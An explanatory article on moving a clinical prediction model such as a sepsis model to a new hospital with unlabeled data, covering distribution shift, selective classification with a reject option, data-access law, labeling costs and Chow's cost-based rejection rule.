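# Using a Clinical AI Model at a New Hospital with Unlabeled Patient Data, and Why It Should Be Able to Decline

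## A model trained at one hospital and used at another

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that estimates something hospital staff do not yet know about a patient, such as whether a breast mass is malignant or whether the patient is about to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It bases the estimate on data such as age, vital signs, laboratory results or a scan. Developers fit the model to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. Hospitals often use a model that others developed with data from patients elsewhere, and no two hospitals have quite the same patients, equipment or record-keeping practices.

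Epic Systems, a U.S. company that sells electronic health record software, released the second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and by its own count 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its AUROC, a measure of how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites. Sepsis occurred in 2.2% of encounters at one system and 7.1% at another. The model scores patients from 0 to 100, and the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used Emory's threshold. All four systems had tuned the model on their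 own past patients before using it, so these differences remained even after tuning. The study has no figures for the untuned model.

That kind of tuning requires past patients with known outcomes, which a hospital may not have. Suppose hospital A trained a sepsis model on its own admissions, each with a physician-checked diagnosis, and hospital B has just installed it. B's database holds vital signs and blood tests from thousands of past admissions, but nobody has reviewed them to determine who had sepsis. An automatic rule can partly replace this review. Wong and colleagues counted a case when organ dysfunction coincided with an order for cultures and antibiotics. But they concede that such rules agree imperfectly with physician review, and theirs could not detect sepsis in a patient whom nobody treated. Imaging departments have a similar problem. Huang, Chaudhari and colleagues (2022)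 point out in *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* that hospitals have plenty of images, but expert annotation costs too much to do at scale.

The label is the correct answer for a patient. Hospital A, whose labeled records trained the model, is the source hospital, and hospital B is the target hospital. The unlabeled target data are B's past admissions without checked diagnoses. Privacy rules and contracts limit how B may use them, but we assume for now that B can use them all.

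### How the two hospitals can differ

Here x is a patient's inputs, y is the label, and p and q are probabilities at hospitals A and B. Three kinds of difference between the hospitals matter, and each leaves a different part of the joint distribution of x and y unchanged.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, so p(x) ≠ q(x), but the probability of each label given the inputs stays the same, so p(y|x) = q(y|x). *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) gives the example of a prostate cancer model trained mostly on younger men and then used on an older population. If a given scan in a 75-year-old man indicates the same risk of cancer in both places, the relationship between scans and cancer in A's records still holds for him, but those records may include very few men like him.

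Label shift is a change in how common each label is (p(y) ≠ q(y)), while the patients with a given label look the same as before (p(x|y) = q(x|y)). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the standard illustration. A pneumonia model is trained on chest X-rays, 0.1% of which show pneumonia. For months it flags about 0.1% of patients, then in January it flags 5%. Pneumonia has become much more common, but it still looks the same on an X-ray.

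Concept shift means that the same inputs carry a different label, or a different chance of it, at the new hospital (p(y|x) ≠ q(y|x)) for reasons other than a change in how common the disease is. Ren, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, found an apparent case among four Boston hospitals in one health system. Each extra day of stay multiplied the odds of readmission within 30 days by 0.981 at Massachusetts General Hospital and by 1.013 at Brigham and Women's Hospital. Over ten days, the odds fall 17% at the first hospital and rise 14% at the second, so a model from the first would wrongly lower the predicted risk of long-stay patients at the second. The evidence is not conclusive, because the predictors were weak everywhere except Massachusetts General and some factor missing from the records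 could explain the reversal.

The distinction between the first two shifts matters in practice because the same unlabeled data can fit both. Suppose a certain shadow appears on the X-rays of half of all pneumonia patients and 1% of everyone else. If 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, then out of 100,000 patients, 50 have pneumonia and the shadow, and 999 have the shadow alone, so a patient with the shadow has about a 5% chance of pneumonia. If the pneumonia rate rises to 5%, the counts become 2,500 and 950, and the chance rises to 72%. Without labels, B sees only that the share of X-rays with the shadow has risen from about 1% to about 3.5%. If B treats this as covariate shift, it would conclude that a patient with the shadow still has a 5% chance of pneumonia and the model needs no correction, but if B treats it as label shift, it would conclude that the model badly underestimates the risk.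 Lipton and colleagues state that the task is impossible without assumptions about what changed.

Real pairs of hospitals tend to show several kinds of shift at once. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* describes a model from Duke University that was tested on younger patients at Emory and older ones in a third data set. The proportion of malignant cases also differed, at 36 of 78 in the Duke test set, 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in the third. Statistical tests on the inputs are a crude way to judge the size of such differences, because with tens of thousands of patients even a trivial difference is easily significant. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, compared 48 clinical measurements across three large intensive-care databases, two American and one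 Swiss. The two American databases had highly significant differences in 29 measurements, the most of any pair, but medium or large differences in only seven. Each American–Swiss pair had fewer highly significant differences but more than twice as many medium or large ones.

Authors also use these terms differently, so it helps to check which probability each one holds fixed. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* uses "covariate shift" for any change in the inputs, whether or not their relation to the outcome also changes. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) uses "label shift" for a change in the labeling rule itself, which is concept shift under the definitions above.

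### Letting the model decline

An ordinary classifier gives an answer for every patient, including those unlike anyone in hospital A's records, whereas a selective classifier can withhold its answer. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines a selective classifier as a pair (f, g), where f is the classifier and g is a rule that returns 1 for "answer" and 0 for "withhold". Often, g returns 1 only when a confidence score reaches a threshold, so raising the threshold makes the model answer for fewer patients.

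Withholding the model's answer is called rejection, or abstention in many papers. The term implies nothing about the patient. Rejection should be followed by referral, in which a clinician or a further test takes over the case, but it can happen without one. Epic advises hospitals to disregard its sepsis scores from the first hour of care if a complete blood count has not come back, because early scores without one vary too much. This amounts to a crude rejection rule, and at Michigan it left 30% of sepsis encounters with no usable score before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Whether that does any harm depends on who is watching those patients in the meantime.

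Suppose hospital B expects 10,000 patients. Of these, 8,000 resemble hospital A's patients, and the model gets 5% of them wrong. The other 2,000 do not, and it gets 30% of them wrong. If the model answers for everyone, it makes 400 + 600 = 1,000 errors. Rejecting the 2,000 reduces that to 400 errors but leaves B with 2,000 referrals to handle.

| Rule at hospital B | Answered | Model errors | Referrals | Errors as share of answered | Errors as share of all |
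|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Reject the 2,000 unfamiliar patients | 8,000 | 400 | 2,000 | 5% | 4% |
| Reject 2,000 patients at random | 8,000 | 800 | 2,000 | 10% | 8% |

The acceptance rate, the share of patients the model answers, is 80% in the second row. Machine-learning papers mostly call this "coverage", a word statisticians also use for how often a set of possible answers contains the true one. The 400 errors are 5% of the patients answered, which is the selective error, and 4% of all patients. The 4% is the selective error multiplied by the acceptance rate (0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04). Papers report both figures. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) call the general form of the 4% figure "generalized risk" in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, and Goldwasser and colleagues also count errors that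 way.

A patient who has just received an answer should care about the selective error, which is 5% of answered patients. A hospital adding up the model's mistakes needs the 4%, which is the share of all patients who receive a wrong answer. However, rejecting patients at random also lowers this share, from 10% to 8% in the last row of the table, and a model that rejected everyone would score zero. Random rejection does not change the selective error. A paper that reports only the share of all patients should therefore also report the acceptance rate.

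The example makes rejection look better than it is in some ways. The model would have been correct for 1,400 of the 2,000 patients it declined to assess, and the table leaves out the mistakes clinicians will make on those patients. Whether 600 fewer model errors justify 2,000 referrals depends on the harm of each error and the burden of each referral. The referrals may also fall mostly on one group of patients, and Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such uneven rejection can itself do harm. In such cases, they would prefer that developers collect more varied training data or not use machine learning.

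B does not know the error rates. It can use its unlabeled records to estimate the split between 8,000 familiar and 2,000 unfamiliar patients. The 5% error rate for familiar patients comes from A, and it applies at B only if the relation between inputs and labels is the same. Nobody can measure the 30% rate for unfamiliar patients until someone labels some of them.

### When the inputs become available

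B can get hold of unlabeled inputs at three points, and its options narrow or widen accordingly.

Before go-live, B has a stored batch of records, such as last year's admissions. It can check that its units and field names match A's, compare its patients with A's, and count how many a given rule would reject to estimate how many referrals to staff for. It can also use the batch to build the rejection rule itself, adapt the model, or pick out the most unusual records and pay for labels on those first. B can do all of this before the model affects anyone's care, but stored records can be tidier than live ones. A blood count in last year's file may have arrived three hours after the model would have needed it.

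A silent trial exposes that sort of problem. The model runs on live patients, but staff do not see its output. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) call this stage the bridge from bench to bedside in *The silent trial*. B learns which inputs arrive in time, how many alerts and rejections the model produces on a typical day, and whether this month's patients still resemble last year's. B can also wait for outcomes and collect labels that the model could not have influenced. A silent trial cannot test referral, because no clinician sees the rejections. It is also not always possible. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied already relied on the older Epic model for alerts, so they could not run both versions silently side by side. They switched to the new version and kept the old one running in the background.

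After the model goes live, the hospital keeps collecting inputs, which are now mainly useful as a warning. Checking accuracy requires a steady supply of new labels, as Huang and colleagues note, but a hospital can compare incoming data with the training data without any labels. This comparison can detect problems that nobody thought to track. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* found considerable drops in performance on poor-quality images and on patients with other illnesses, and hospitals may not routinely record image quality or these other illnesses. Even a late warning can be useful. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a cluster of odd lung scans in early 2020, which were unremarkable individually but together could have pointed to a new disease. By the time a late warning comes, however, the model has already made predictions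 for those patients. It has also begun to affect the data, because a sepsis alert may prompt the culture and antibiotic orders that later count as evidence of sepsis. Wong and colleagues looked for signs of this effect and found sepsis rates in line with earlier years.

### Reject the patient, reject the site, or adapt

Rejecting individual patients suits a hospital like B in the example, where most patients resemble those in the training data and a minority do not. It does little about concept shift, because a patient whose inputs look ordinary passes the check even if those inputs mean something different at B.

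Sometimes a model fails across a whole site. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* reports on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. Its AUROC was 0.942 on its home database and 0.834 and 0.868 on two others. On a database from Amsterdam it was 0.489, no better than chance, although the researchers had confirmed that the inputs matched in field and unit. Declining to predict for the most unusual tenth of patients is unlikely to fix such a model, and the sensible course is not to install it as it stands. At B, all 10,000 patients would then get the care they would have had without the model, with neither its errors nor its benefits. However, the researchers needed labels to discover the failure in Amsterdam, and it is harder to say whether the inputs alone would have revealed it.

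The remaining option is to change the model. If B has only unlabeled data, it can have A's records reweighted so that patients like B's count for more, and then retrain the model on them. Ren and colleagues tried this in Boston and it did not help, as expected if the relation between inputs and readmission differed between hospitals. Improvement is more likely with local labels. In the sepsis comparison by Tranchellini and colleagues, models moved unchanged had AUROCs of about 0.60 to 0.69, while models trained on all the labeled local data reached 0.70 to 0.77.

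The advantage of adapting the model is that every patient still gets an answer. If adaptation halved the error rate on B's 2,000 unfamiliar patients, the model would make 700 errors in total with no referrals, and some hospitals would prefer that to 400 errors and 2,000 referrals. But the model also answers everyone when adaptation fails, and B can't tell from the answers alone whether it has failed. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes a correction method whose last step is to deploy the new model if its risk is acceptable. To judge that risk, B must either assume that label shift is the only change or get some labels.

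## When unlabeled records are available and what labels cost

So far, hospital B has been able to use thousands of past admissions, none of which has a checked diagnosis. At a real hospital, privacy law or a contract may block access to some records, but some labels may already be in the database.

### Who may use which records

Access to unlabeled records is easiest for a hospital that runs the model on its own servers. The South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust, which provides mental health care in four London boroughs, has used electronic records in all its services since 2006. Its search system for anonymized records covers over 400,000 patients, according to *Predicting high-cost care in a mental health setting*. Not all of this data was ready to use. Much of it was in free text, and extracting symptoms alone took more than 50 language-processing programs.

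In the United States, the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, lets a hospital use identifiable records for its own "health care operations" without asking each patient. Operations include quality assessment and improvement, so B may check whether an installed model suits its patients. If B's main aim is to produce knowledge that applies elsewhere, the same work counts as research under HIPAA. B then needs the patients' authorization, a waiver from a review board, or records with identifying details removed. This need not be a large obstacle. The ethics board at the University of California, Davis exempted *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, a study of a local risk model, from review and informed consent.

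The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, prohibits hospitals in the European Union from using health data unless an exception applies. The exceptions include providing care, managing health services and doing scientific research with safeguards. National law sets many of the details, so the approvals needed for the same check on a model may differ between member states.

Some hospitals send their records to a vendor instead. *Primary Hyperparathyroidism and Cardiovascular Disease* describes how a Spanish hospital did this with Savana, a company that extracts information from clinical notes. The records were pseudonymized, meaning that identifying details were replaced with codes, before they went to Savana's servers. Under the GDPR, pseudonymized records are still personal data for a hospital that can reverse the codes. A vendor working on the hospital's behalf must follow the hospital's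 instructions, and it needs its own legal basis to use the records for its own products. Similarly, under HIPAA, the vendor signs a contract as a "business associate" and may use the records only as the contract and the law allow.

Removing identifying details can also remove information that B's comparison needs. Longo, Merone and colleagues (2026), in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, list the scanner's serial number and the scan date among details that can identify a patient. Without them, a vendor may be unable to tell that all the odd images came from one machine, or that they began in the week of a software update. Longo and colleagues recommend a standard procedure that removes the identifying fields but keeps the technical scan settings, because differences in those settings can make a model fail.

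### When the vendor keeps the source data

Many methods need the inputs from A's and B's records together. These include estimating the density ratio (how much more common a given kind of patient is at B than at A), reweighting A's records, and training a program to tell A's patients from B's.

Most hospitals with predictive models have at least one from an outside company. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analyzed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals. Among those with predictive AI, 74% had models from the company that supplied their record system, 68% had models from another company and 55% had models of their own. Many had models from more than one of these sources. A vendor may consider its training data a trade secret, or may have promised the hospitals that supplied the data not to share it.

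Under HIPAA, hospital A may share identifiable records for B's operations only when both hospitals have or had a relationship with the patient, and most of A's patients have never been to B. To share those patients' records, A would have to remove the identifying details, or remove most of them and have B sign an agreement on how it will use the data.

The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) includes a question on how many of a hospital's AI tools come with information on their development and testing, such as details of the training data. A hospital could answer "all" without having any of the training data. A summary of A's data helps, since B can compare its average age or its share of missing blood tests with A's. But two hospitals can have the same average age and the same rate of kidney disease while one has far more young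 patients with the disease, and separate averages would not reveal this difference.

The vendor could instead do the comparison on records that B sends, or supply a rejection rule already built from A's data. Huang and colleagues describe another option, federated learning, in which each hospital trains a shared model on its own records behind its own firewall. They cite studies where this performed nearly as well as pooling the data. However, federated learning requires A's cooperation, which B may not be able to get years after the vendor finished the model.

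The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that entered into force in March 2025, may eventually make it easier to get records from several hospitals. National bodies will issue permits to use health data in secure computing environments for purposes that include training and testing algorithms. Most of these provisions apply only from March 2029, and they will help little if a model's training data are held outside the EU.

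The EU AI Act will also give hospitals a reason to ask vendors about their data. A hospital that uses a high-risk AI system, a category that includes many medical devices, will have to ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. This duty does not yet apply to such devices. The hospital can do much of this check with unlabeled records if the vendor states clearly which patients the system is for.

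### Labels that arrive without any review

Whether B lacks labels depends on what the model predicts. Death within 30 days of admission can be labeled without an expert, and the label is complete a month later if the hospital learns of deaths that happen elsewhere. The Davis model in the BE-FAIR study predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned hospital stay or emergency visit in the next 12 months. The team used patient data up to October 2021 and counted outcomes until October 2022. It used insurance claims as well as the hospital's records, and claims can capture emergency visits to other hospitals.

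For outcomes like these, last year's records already contain the labels. B can run the model on them and measure its errors without the assumptions that unlabeled data require. Labels are missing only for patients whose 30 days or 12 months are not yet over. Those recent patients matter if something has just changed, such as a new scanner or a new disease arriving.

Partial follow-up can also mislead. A patient who goes to the emergency department in week two can be labeled positive that week, but a patient who doesn't go can be labeled negative only after the full 12 months. After three months, every settled label is therefore positive, and a hospital that calculated an error rate from those labels alone would conclude that the model badly underestimates risk.

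Some free labels measure something other than what the hospital wants to know. Huang and colleagues describe a model that used health spending as a stand-in for how sick patients were. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the model underestimated how sick Black patients were. B could have had plenty of spending data, and the model would have looked accurate when tested against them.

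Diagnosis codes, which hospitals record largely for billing, can be poor labels too. At Stanford Hospital, researchers compared them with manual review of pathology reports that mentioned glioblastoma, a brain cancer. The codes identified 62% of the reports that confirmed a new diagnosis and excluded only 46% of the others. Because every report contained the word "glioblastoma", this was harder than finding glioblastoma patients in a whole hospital, but a researcher building a set of cases would face much the same task.

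### The cost of chart review

Someone usually has to read the chart or the image to label sepsis, a tumor on a scan or the reason for a readmission. The description "plentiful inputs, scarce labels" fits these cases best. *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records* calls manual review slow and inconsistent, and notes that major academic centers spend millions on manual data reporting. That spending covers many kinds of reporting, so it does not give a price per label. In imaging, Huang and colleagues point out that most public COVID-19 image collections that passed a review for bias had only several hundred labeled images.

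B can estimate how long labeling would take. For example, to measure the share of sepsis cases the model catches to within about 10 percentage points, it needs roughly 100 confirmed cases. Reviewers would have to read about 4,500 randomly chosen charts at the lowest sepsis rate that Wong and colleagues found, 2.2% of encounters, or about 1,400 at the highest, 7.1%. Assuming 15 minutes per chart, which is optimistic for a long stay in intensive care, the review would take about 1,140 hours at the lower rate or 350 hours at the higher. B could save time by reading only the charts the model flagged, but then it would learn nothing about the cases the model missed.

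Paying for the hours does not guarantee good labels. Longo and colleagues advise having reviewers label some of the same cases and measuring their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each find sepsis in 50 of 1,000 charts, but only 25 of those charts are the same. Each reviewer rejects half of the other's sepsis cases, yet they agree on 950 charts, or 95%. Two people who each picked 50 charts at random would agree on about 90.5%, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. Longo and colleagues warn that such noise limits how well a model can perform, whatever its design. It also limits how precisely B can measure the model's errors.

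Software can do part of the review. In *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records*, a language model agreed closely with human reviewers, cut review time by more than 90%, and found an outcome the reviewers had missed. If the same saving held for sepsis, B's 1,140 hours would fall to about 110. It may not hold, because the study dealt with a defined task in one clinical setting and sepsis is hard to define.

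When software and people disagree, the people are sometimes wrong. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, cite a study of hospital quality measures in which human error explained nearly half of the disagreements. They recommend deciding each disagreement separately. They also caution that people who see the AI's answer first may accept it without enough scrutiny, so B should have at least some charts labeled by reviewers who have not seen that answer.

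### Letting a classifier decline the hard charts

The Stanford researchers used selective classifiers so that people would have to read fewer pathology reports. To decide how readily a model should decline, they asked clinicians and chart reviewers how many charts they would read to avoid one mistake. They averaged six replies, after dropping a seventh as an outlier, and counted a false positive as 13.5 times as bad as a declined chart and a false negative as 8 times as bad.

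The researchers then set two cutoffs on the predicted probability to minimize the total cost. Charts above the upper cutoff counted as positive, charts below the lower cutoff counted as negative, and a person read the rest.

| Finding in the pathology report | Charts left to people | Sensitivity, always answering → selective | Specificity, always answering → selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| New glioblastoma | 43% | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.79 → 0.96 |
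| Removal of a rectal cancer | 9% | 0.87 → 0.93 | 0.92 → 0.93 |
| Low anterior resection (removal of part of the rectum) | 10% | 0.71 → 0.91 | 0.99 → 1.00 |
| Abdominoperineal resection (removal of the rectum and anus) | 5% | 0.81 → 0.91 | 0.99 → 0.99 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model labels positive, and specificity is the share of non-cases it labels negative. The selective figures cover only the charts the model labeled, so part of the improvement comes from leaving out the hard ones. This is a fair way to judge a system in which people read the hard charts, although the final data set also contains the readers' mistakes.

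The savings are smaller when the labels needed to build the model are included. For glioblastoma, people first read the charts of 629 of the 1,195 eligible patients. If the model then handled 57% of the remaining 566, it would spare people from reading about 320 patients' charts, or 27% of the total. The saving approaches 57% only when a hospital has many more charts to read. The results also varied by task. When the group extended the work to depression in clinical notes and tried several kinds of classifier and several sets of costs, the models declined from 0% to 97% of notes, and the total cost ranged from 58% lower to 9% higher.

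### Labels that treatment has changed

A label can arrive quickly and cost little but still be wrong for B's purpose because someone acted on the prediction. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra care. The alerts lead to treatment that prevents half of these cases, so the record shows 20 deteriorations. Only 20% of the alerts then appear correct, although 40% were, and more effective treatment would make the model look even worse. Poursoltan and colleagues describe this effect and warn that a hospital can mistake it for a real decline in the model's performance. If B retrained on these labels, the new model would learn to predict a lower risk for such patients and might stop flagging them.

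Sepsis alerts can also have the opposite effect, raising the number of recorded sepsis cases by prompting more cultures and antibiotics. B cannot assume that the two effects cancel out. Labels from before go-live or from a silent trial avoid both effects, but they still reflect ordinary care. If doctors already give antibiotics early to patients who look ill, some of those patients never develop sepsis, and their records are labeled "no sepsis" although the early signs were real.

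Poursoltan and colleagues recommend randomizing who receives alerts once they are live, where feasible, or using methods such as comparing units that adopted the model at different times. These designs estimate whether the alerts help patients, but they don't recover B's missing label for a patient who received treatment.

### How many hospitals test their models

In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) asked U.S. hospitals with predictive models whether they had evaluated the models on data from their own hospital or health system. The latest figures on local testing are for 2024.

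| Evaluation on local data, 2024 | At least a few models | All or most models | Respondent did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after go-live | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Published figures for 2023 can look much lower because of how hospitals were counted. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* puts accuracy testing at 61%. Chang and colleagues report 63% for hospitals that tested all or most of their models and 80% for those that tested any. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports 62.6% for all or most models in 2023 and 70.7% in 2024. The 2023 figures of 61%, 62.6% and 63% are so close that they probably come from the same survey, so they provide little independent confirmation.

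Independent hospitals are much less likely to test their models. In 2024, 76% of hospitals in a larger system had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. For bias, the figures were 62% and 31%. Independent hospitals may also have more reason to test, because they are less likely to resemble the large centers where developers tend to get their data.

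The survey probably overstates how much is known about each site. Hospitals reported on themselves, and about half of those invited responded. A hospital in a larger system could answer yes based on data from a sister hospital. The survey also did not cover what hospitals used as labels, so a year of checked diagnoses and a quick comparison with billing codes would both count. The American Hospital Association repeated the question in 2025, but Richwine and colleagues' analysis of that year's survey covers which hospitals use AI and where they get it, and gives no testing rates.

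### Where the inputs run out

On the first day at a new site, there may be no stored batch. The same can happen at an old hospital that has just changed its record system, because years of admissions may be in a format the model cannot read. Until staff convert those records or new patients accumulate, B has nothing to compare with A.

Small hospitals have too few records to measure a model's performance precisely. Half of the hospitals that the U.S. government designates "critical access", which are remote and have at most about 25 beds, used predictive AI in 2024. One with 1,000 admissions a year and a 2.2% sepsis rate would see 22 sepsis cases a year. Even if it reviewed all of that year's charts, it could estimate the share of cases the model catches only to within about 20 percentage points. Collecting 100 cases would take four and a half years, and by then the model or the patients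 would probably have changed.

A large hospital has the same difficulty with rare groups. If 0.2% of B's 10,000 patients have a particular inherited disease, B has only 20 such patients. Even if B labeled all 20 and the model was right every time, the true error rate for such patients could still be as high as 14%. Their unlabeled records are not much more help, since 20 patients are too few to show what is normal for the group.

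An urgent case, such as a patient who arrives unconscious in the emergency department, needs a decision in minutes, so B cannot use a method that must process hundreds of new patients together. B can still apply a rejection rule that it built beforehand, because checking one patient against a finished rule takes very little time.

Plentiful records can also be misleading when two systems store the same thing differently. Creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, might read 1.0 at A and 88 at B for the same patient, because A reports it in milligrams per deciliter and B in micromoles per liter. A model that treated B's values as if they were in A's units would find kidney failure in nearly every patient. A good rejection rule would reject nearly all of them, which would alert the staff. The staff are less likely to notice if B's system fills in missing tests with normal values, because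 those patients' records resemble A's and pass the check. Scans have similar problems. Longo and colleagues note that scanner makers fill in optional data fields inconsistently and that hospitals have their own conventions for recording the body part and the side of the body.

The table sets out how common settings compare. "Delay" is the time from the prediction to a usable label.

| Setting | Unlabeled inputs at B | Labels at B | Delay | Are inputs plentiful and labels scarce? |
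|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own servers, death within 30 days | Plentiful | Free, if B hears of deaths elsewhere | About a month | Only for recent patients |
| Own servers, hospital stay or emergency visit within 12 months | Plentiful | Free from records and claims | A year | Only for the past year's patients |
| Own servers, sepsis or a finding on a scan | Plentiful | Need chart review or expert reading | Until someone reviews the case | Yes |
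| Vendor receives B's records | Plentiful, minus any fields removed for privacy | Whatever B can supply | As above, plus contract and transfer | Yes, if the contract allows this use |
| Vendor withholds A's data | Plentiful | Same as on B's own servers | Same as on B's own servers | Often, but B cannot compare its patients with A's directly |
| Alerts already guide care | Plentiful | Available, but treatment may have changed them | Depends on the outcome | Inputs yes; the labels are unreliable even when plentiful |
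| First day at a site or on a new record system | None in usable form | None in usable form | Until records accumulate or staff convert old ones | No, both are scarce |
| Small hospital or rare group | Few | Few | Years to collect enough cases | No, both are scarce |
| One urgent decision | One patient | None in time | After the decision | Only if B prepared a rule in advance |
| Fields mapped wrongly | Plentiful but misleading | Depends on the outcome | Depends on the outcome | Not until staff correct the mapping |

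## Why declining can be better than answering

In the example with 10,000 patients, rejecting the 2,000 unfamiliar ones spared hospital B 600 model errors but gave its staff 2,000 referrals. To judge whether that is worthwhile, B has to weigh errors and referrals on the same scale. The standard method comes from early work on character recognition. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, set penalties for errors and rejections in advance and looked for the system with the lowest expected total penalty. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rejection rule and how it trades errors against rejections.

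### Chow's rule

For a given patient, let p be the chance that the model's answer is wrong and e the chance that the reviewer's answer is wrong. An error costs C, whoever makes it, and a referral costs R, mainly for the reviewer's time. The expected costs are:

- answering: p × C
- referring: R + e × C

B should refer the patient when p × C > R + e × C, or equivalently when p > R/C + e. Choosing the lower-cost option for each patient also minimizes the total cost if one patient's referral does not affect anyone else's.

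Suppose an error carries a penalty of 50, a referral carries a penalty of 2, and the reviewer errs 2% of the time. Referring a patient then has an expected penalty of 2 + 0.02 × 50 = 3. Answering has an expected penalty of 50 times the model's chance of error, so the model should decline when that chance is above 6%.

The model's error rate is 5% on B's 8,000 familiar patients, just below this 6% threshold, and 30% on the 2,000 unfamiliar ones, far above it. Answering everyone costs 50,000 units. Rejecting the unfamiliar patients costs 26,000: 20,000 for the remaining model errors, 4,000 for the referrals and 2,000 for the reviewers' 40 errors. Rejecting them would stay worthwhile until a referral cost 14 units. By this measure, even rejecting 2,000 patients at random would save 4,000 units, because the model's average error rate of 10% is above the threshold.

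Chow's rule usually assigns one penalty to every rejection and does not model what happens next. A penalty of 3 gives the same 6% threshold here only because we assumed that the reviewer is equally reliable for every patient. Research on "learning to defer" drops that assumption. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026), the system refers a patient when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the loss from the referral itself. This matters because some patients are as hard for the reviewer as for the model. If both have a 20% chance of error, the expected loss is 10 units when the model answers and 12 when it refers the patient.

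The 50 and the 2 are hard to choose. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note that the losses from errors and rejections may not be in the same unit. The Stanford researchers got around this by asking clinicians how many charts they would read to avoid one mistake. B could instead set a maximum selective error and answer as many patients as that allows, or set the acceptance rate according to how many referrals its staff can take. Franc and colleagues prove that all these approaches lead to the same kind of rule, which is to answer patients whose expected loss is below a threshold and reject those above it. Even a threshold set by staff capacity implies a loss for each referral. If B can refer only patients with more than a 20% chance of error, it is acting as if that loss were (0.20 − 0.02) × 50 = 9 units.

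Some errors are also worse than others. Suppose the penalty is 50 units for a missed case of sepsis and 10 for a false alarm, with the other numbers unchanged. The model should then answer "no sepsis" when the risk is below about 4.5%, answer "sepsis" when it is above about 72%, and decline in between. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two similar thresholds for the probability of disease. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without testing above the upper one, and order the test in between.

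Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that this scheme leads to too little testing because it assumes that a test has a fixed accuracy. Many tests return a number, and the best cutoff depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Assuming a fixed error rate for the reviewer could undervalue referral in the same way, since a reviewer can also take the patient's prior risk into account.

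### How a shift defeats a confidence threshold

The rule depends on the true chance of error, but B has only the model's estimate. The confidence score is usually the model's probability for its top label, as in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025). Suppose the model's estimated chance of error is 3% for an unfamiliar patient, but the true chance is 15%. Because 3% is below the 6% threshold, the model answers, with an expected loss of 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 units, compared with 3 units for referral.

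| Patient | Reported chance of error | True chance of error | Cost of answering | Cost of referring | Decision at a 6% threshold | Units wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, clear | 3% | 3% | 1.5 | 3 | Answer | 0 |
| Familiar, ambiguous | 15% | 15% | 7.5 | 3 | Refer | 0 |
| Unfamiliar, model too confident | 3% | 15% | 7.5 | 3 | Answer | 4.5 |
| Unfamiliar, model too cautious | 15% | 3% | 1.5 | 3 | Refer | 1.5 |

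Shift does harm both by making a patient harder for the model and by leaving the model's estimate too low to trigger a referral. When the model's true chance of error on a patient is 3%, the expected loss is 1.5 units. If the true chance rose to 15% and the model's estimate rose with it, B would refer the patient and the loss would be 3 units. But the estimate stays at 3%, so the model answers and the loss is 7.5 units. Of the 6 extra units, 1.5 come from the patient being harder for the model and 4.5 from the missed referral. This avoidable loss grows with the gap between the model's error rate and the reviewer's, as *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) shows for any pair of classifiers. If the true chance were 30%, the avoidable loss would be 12 units.

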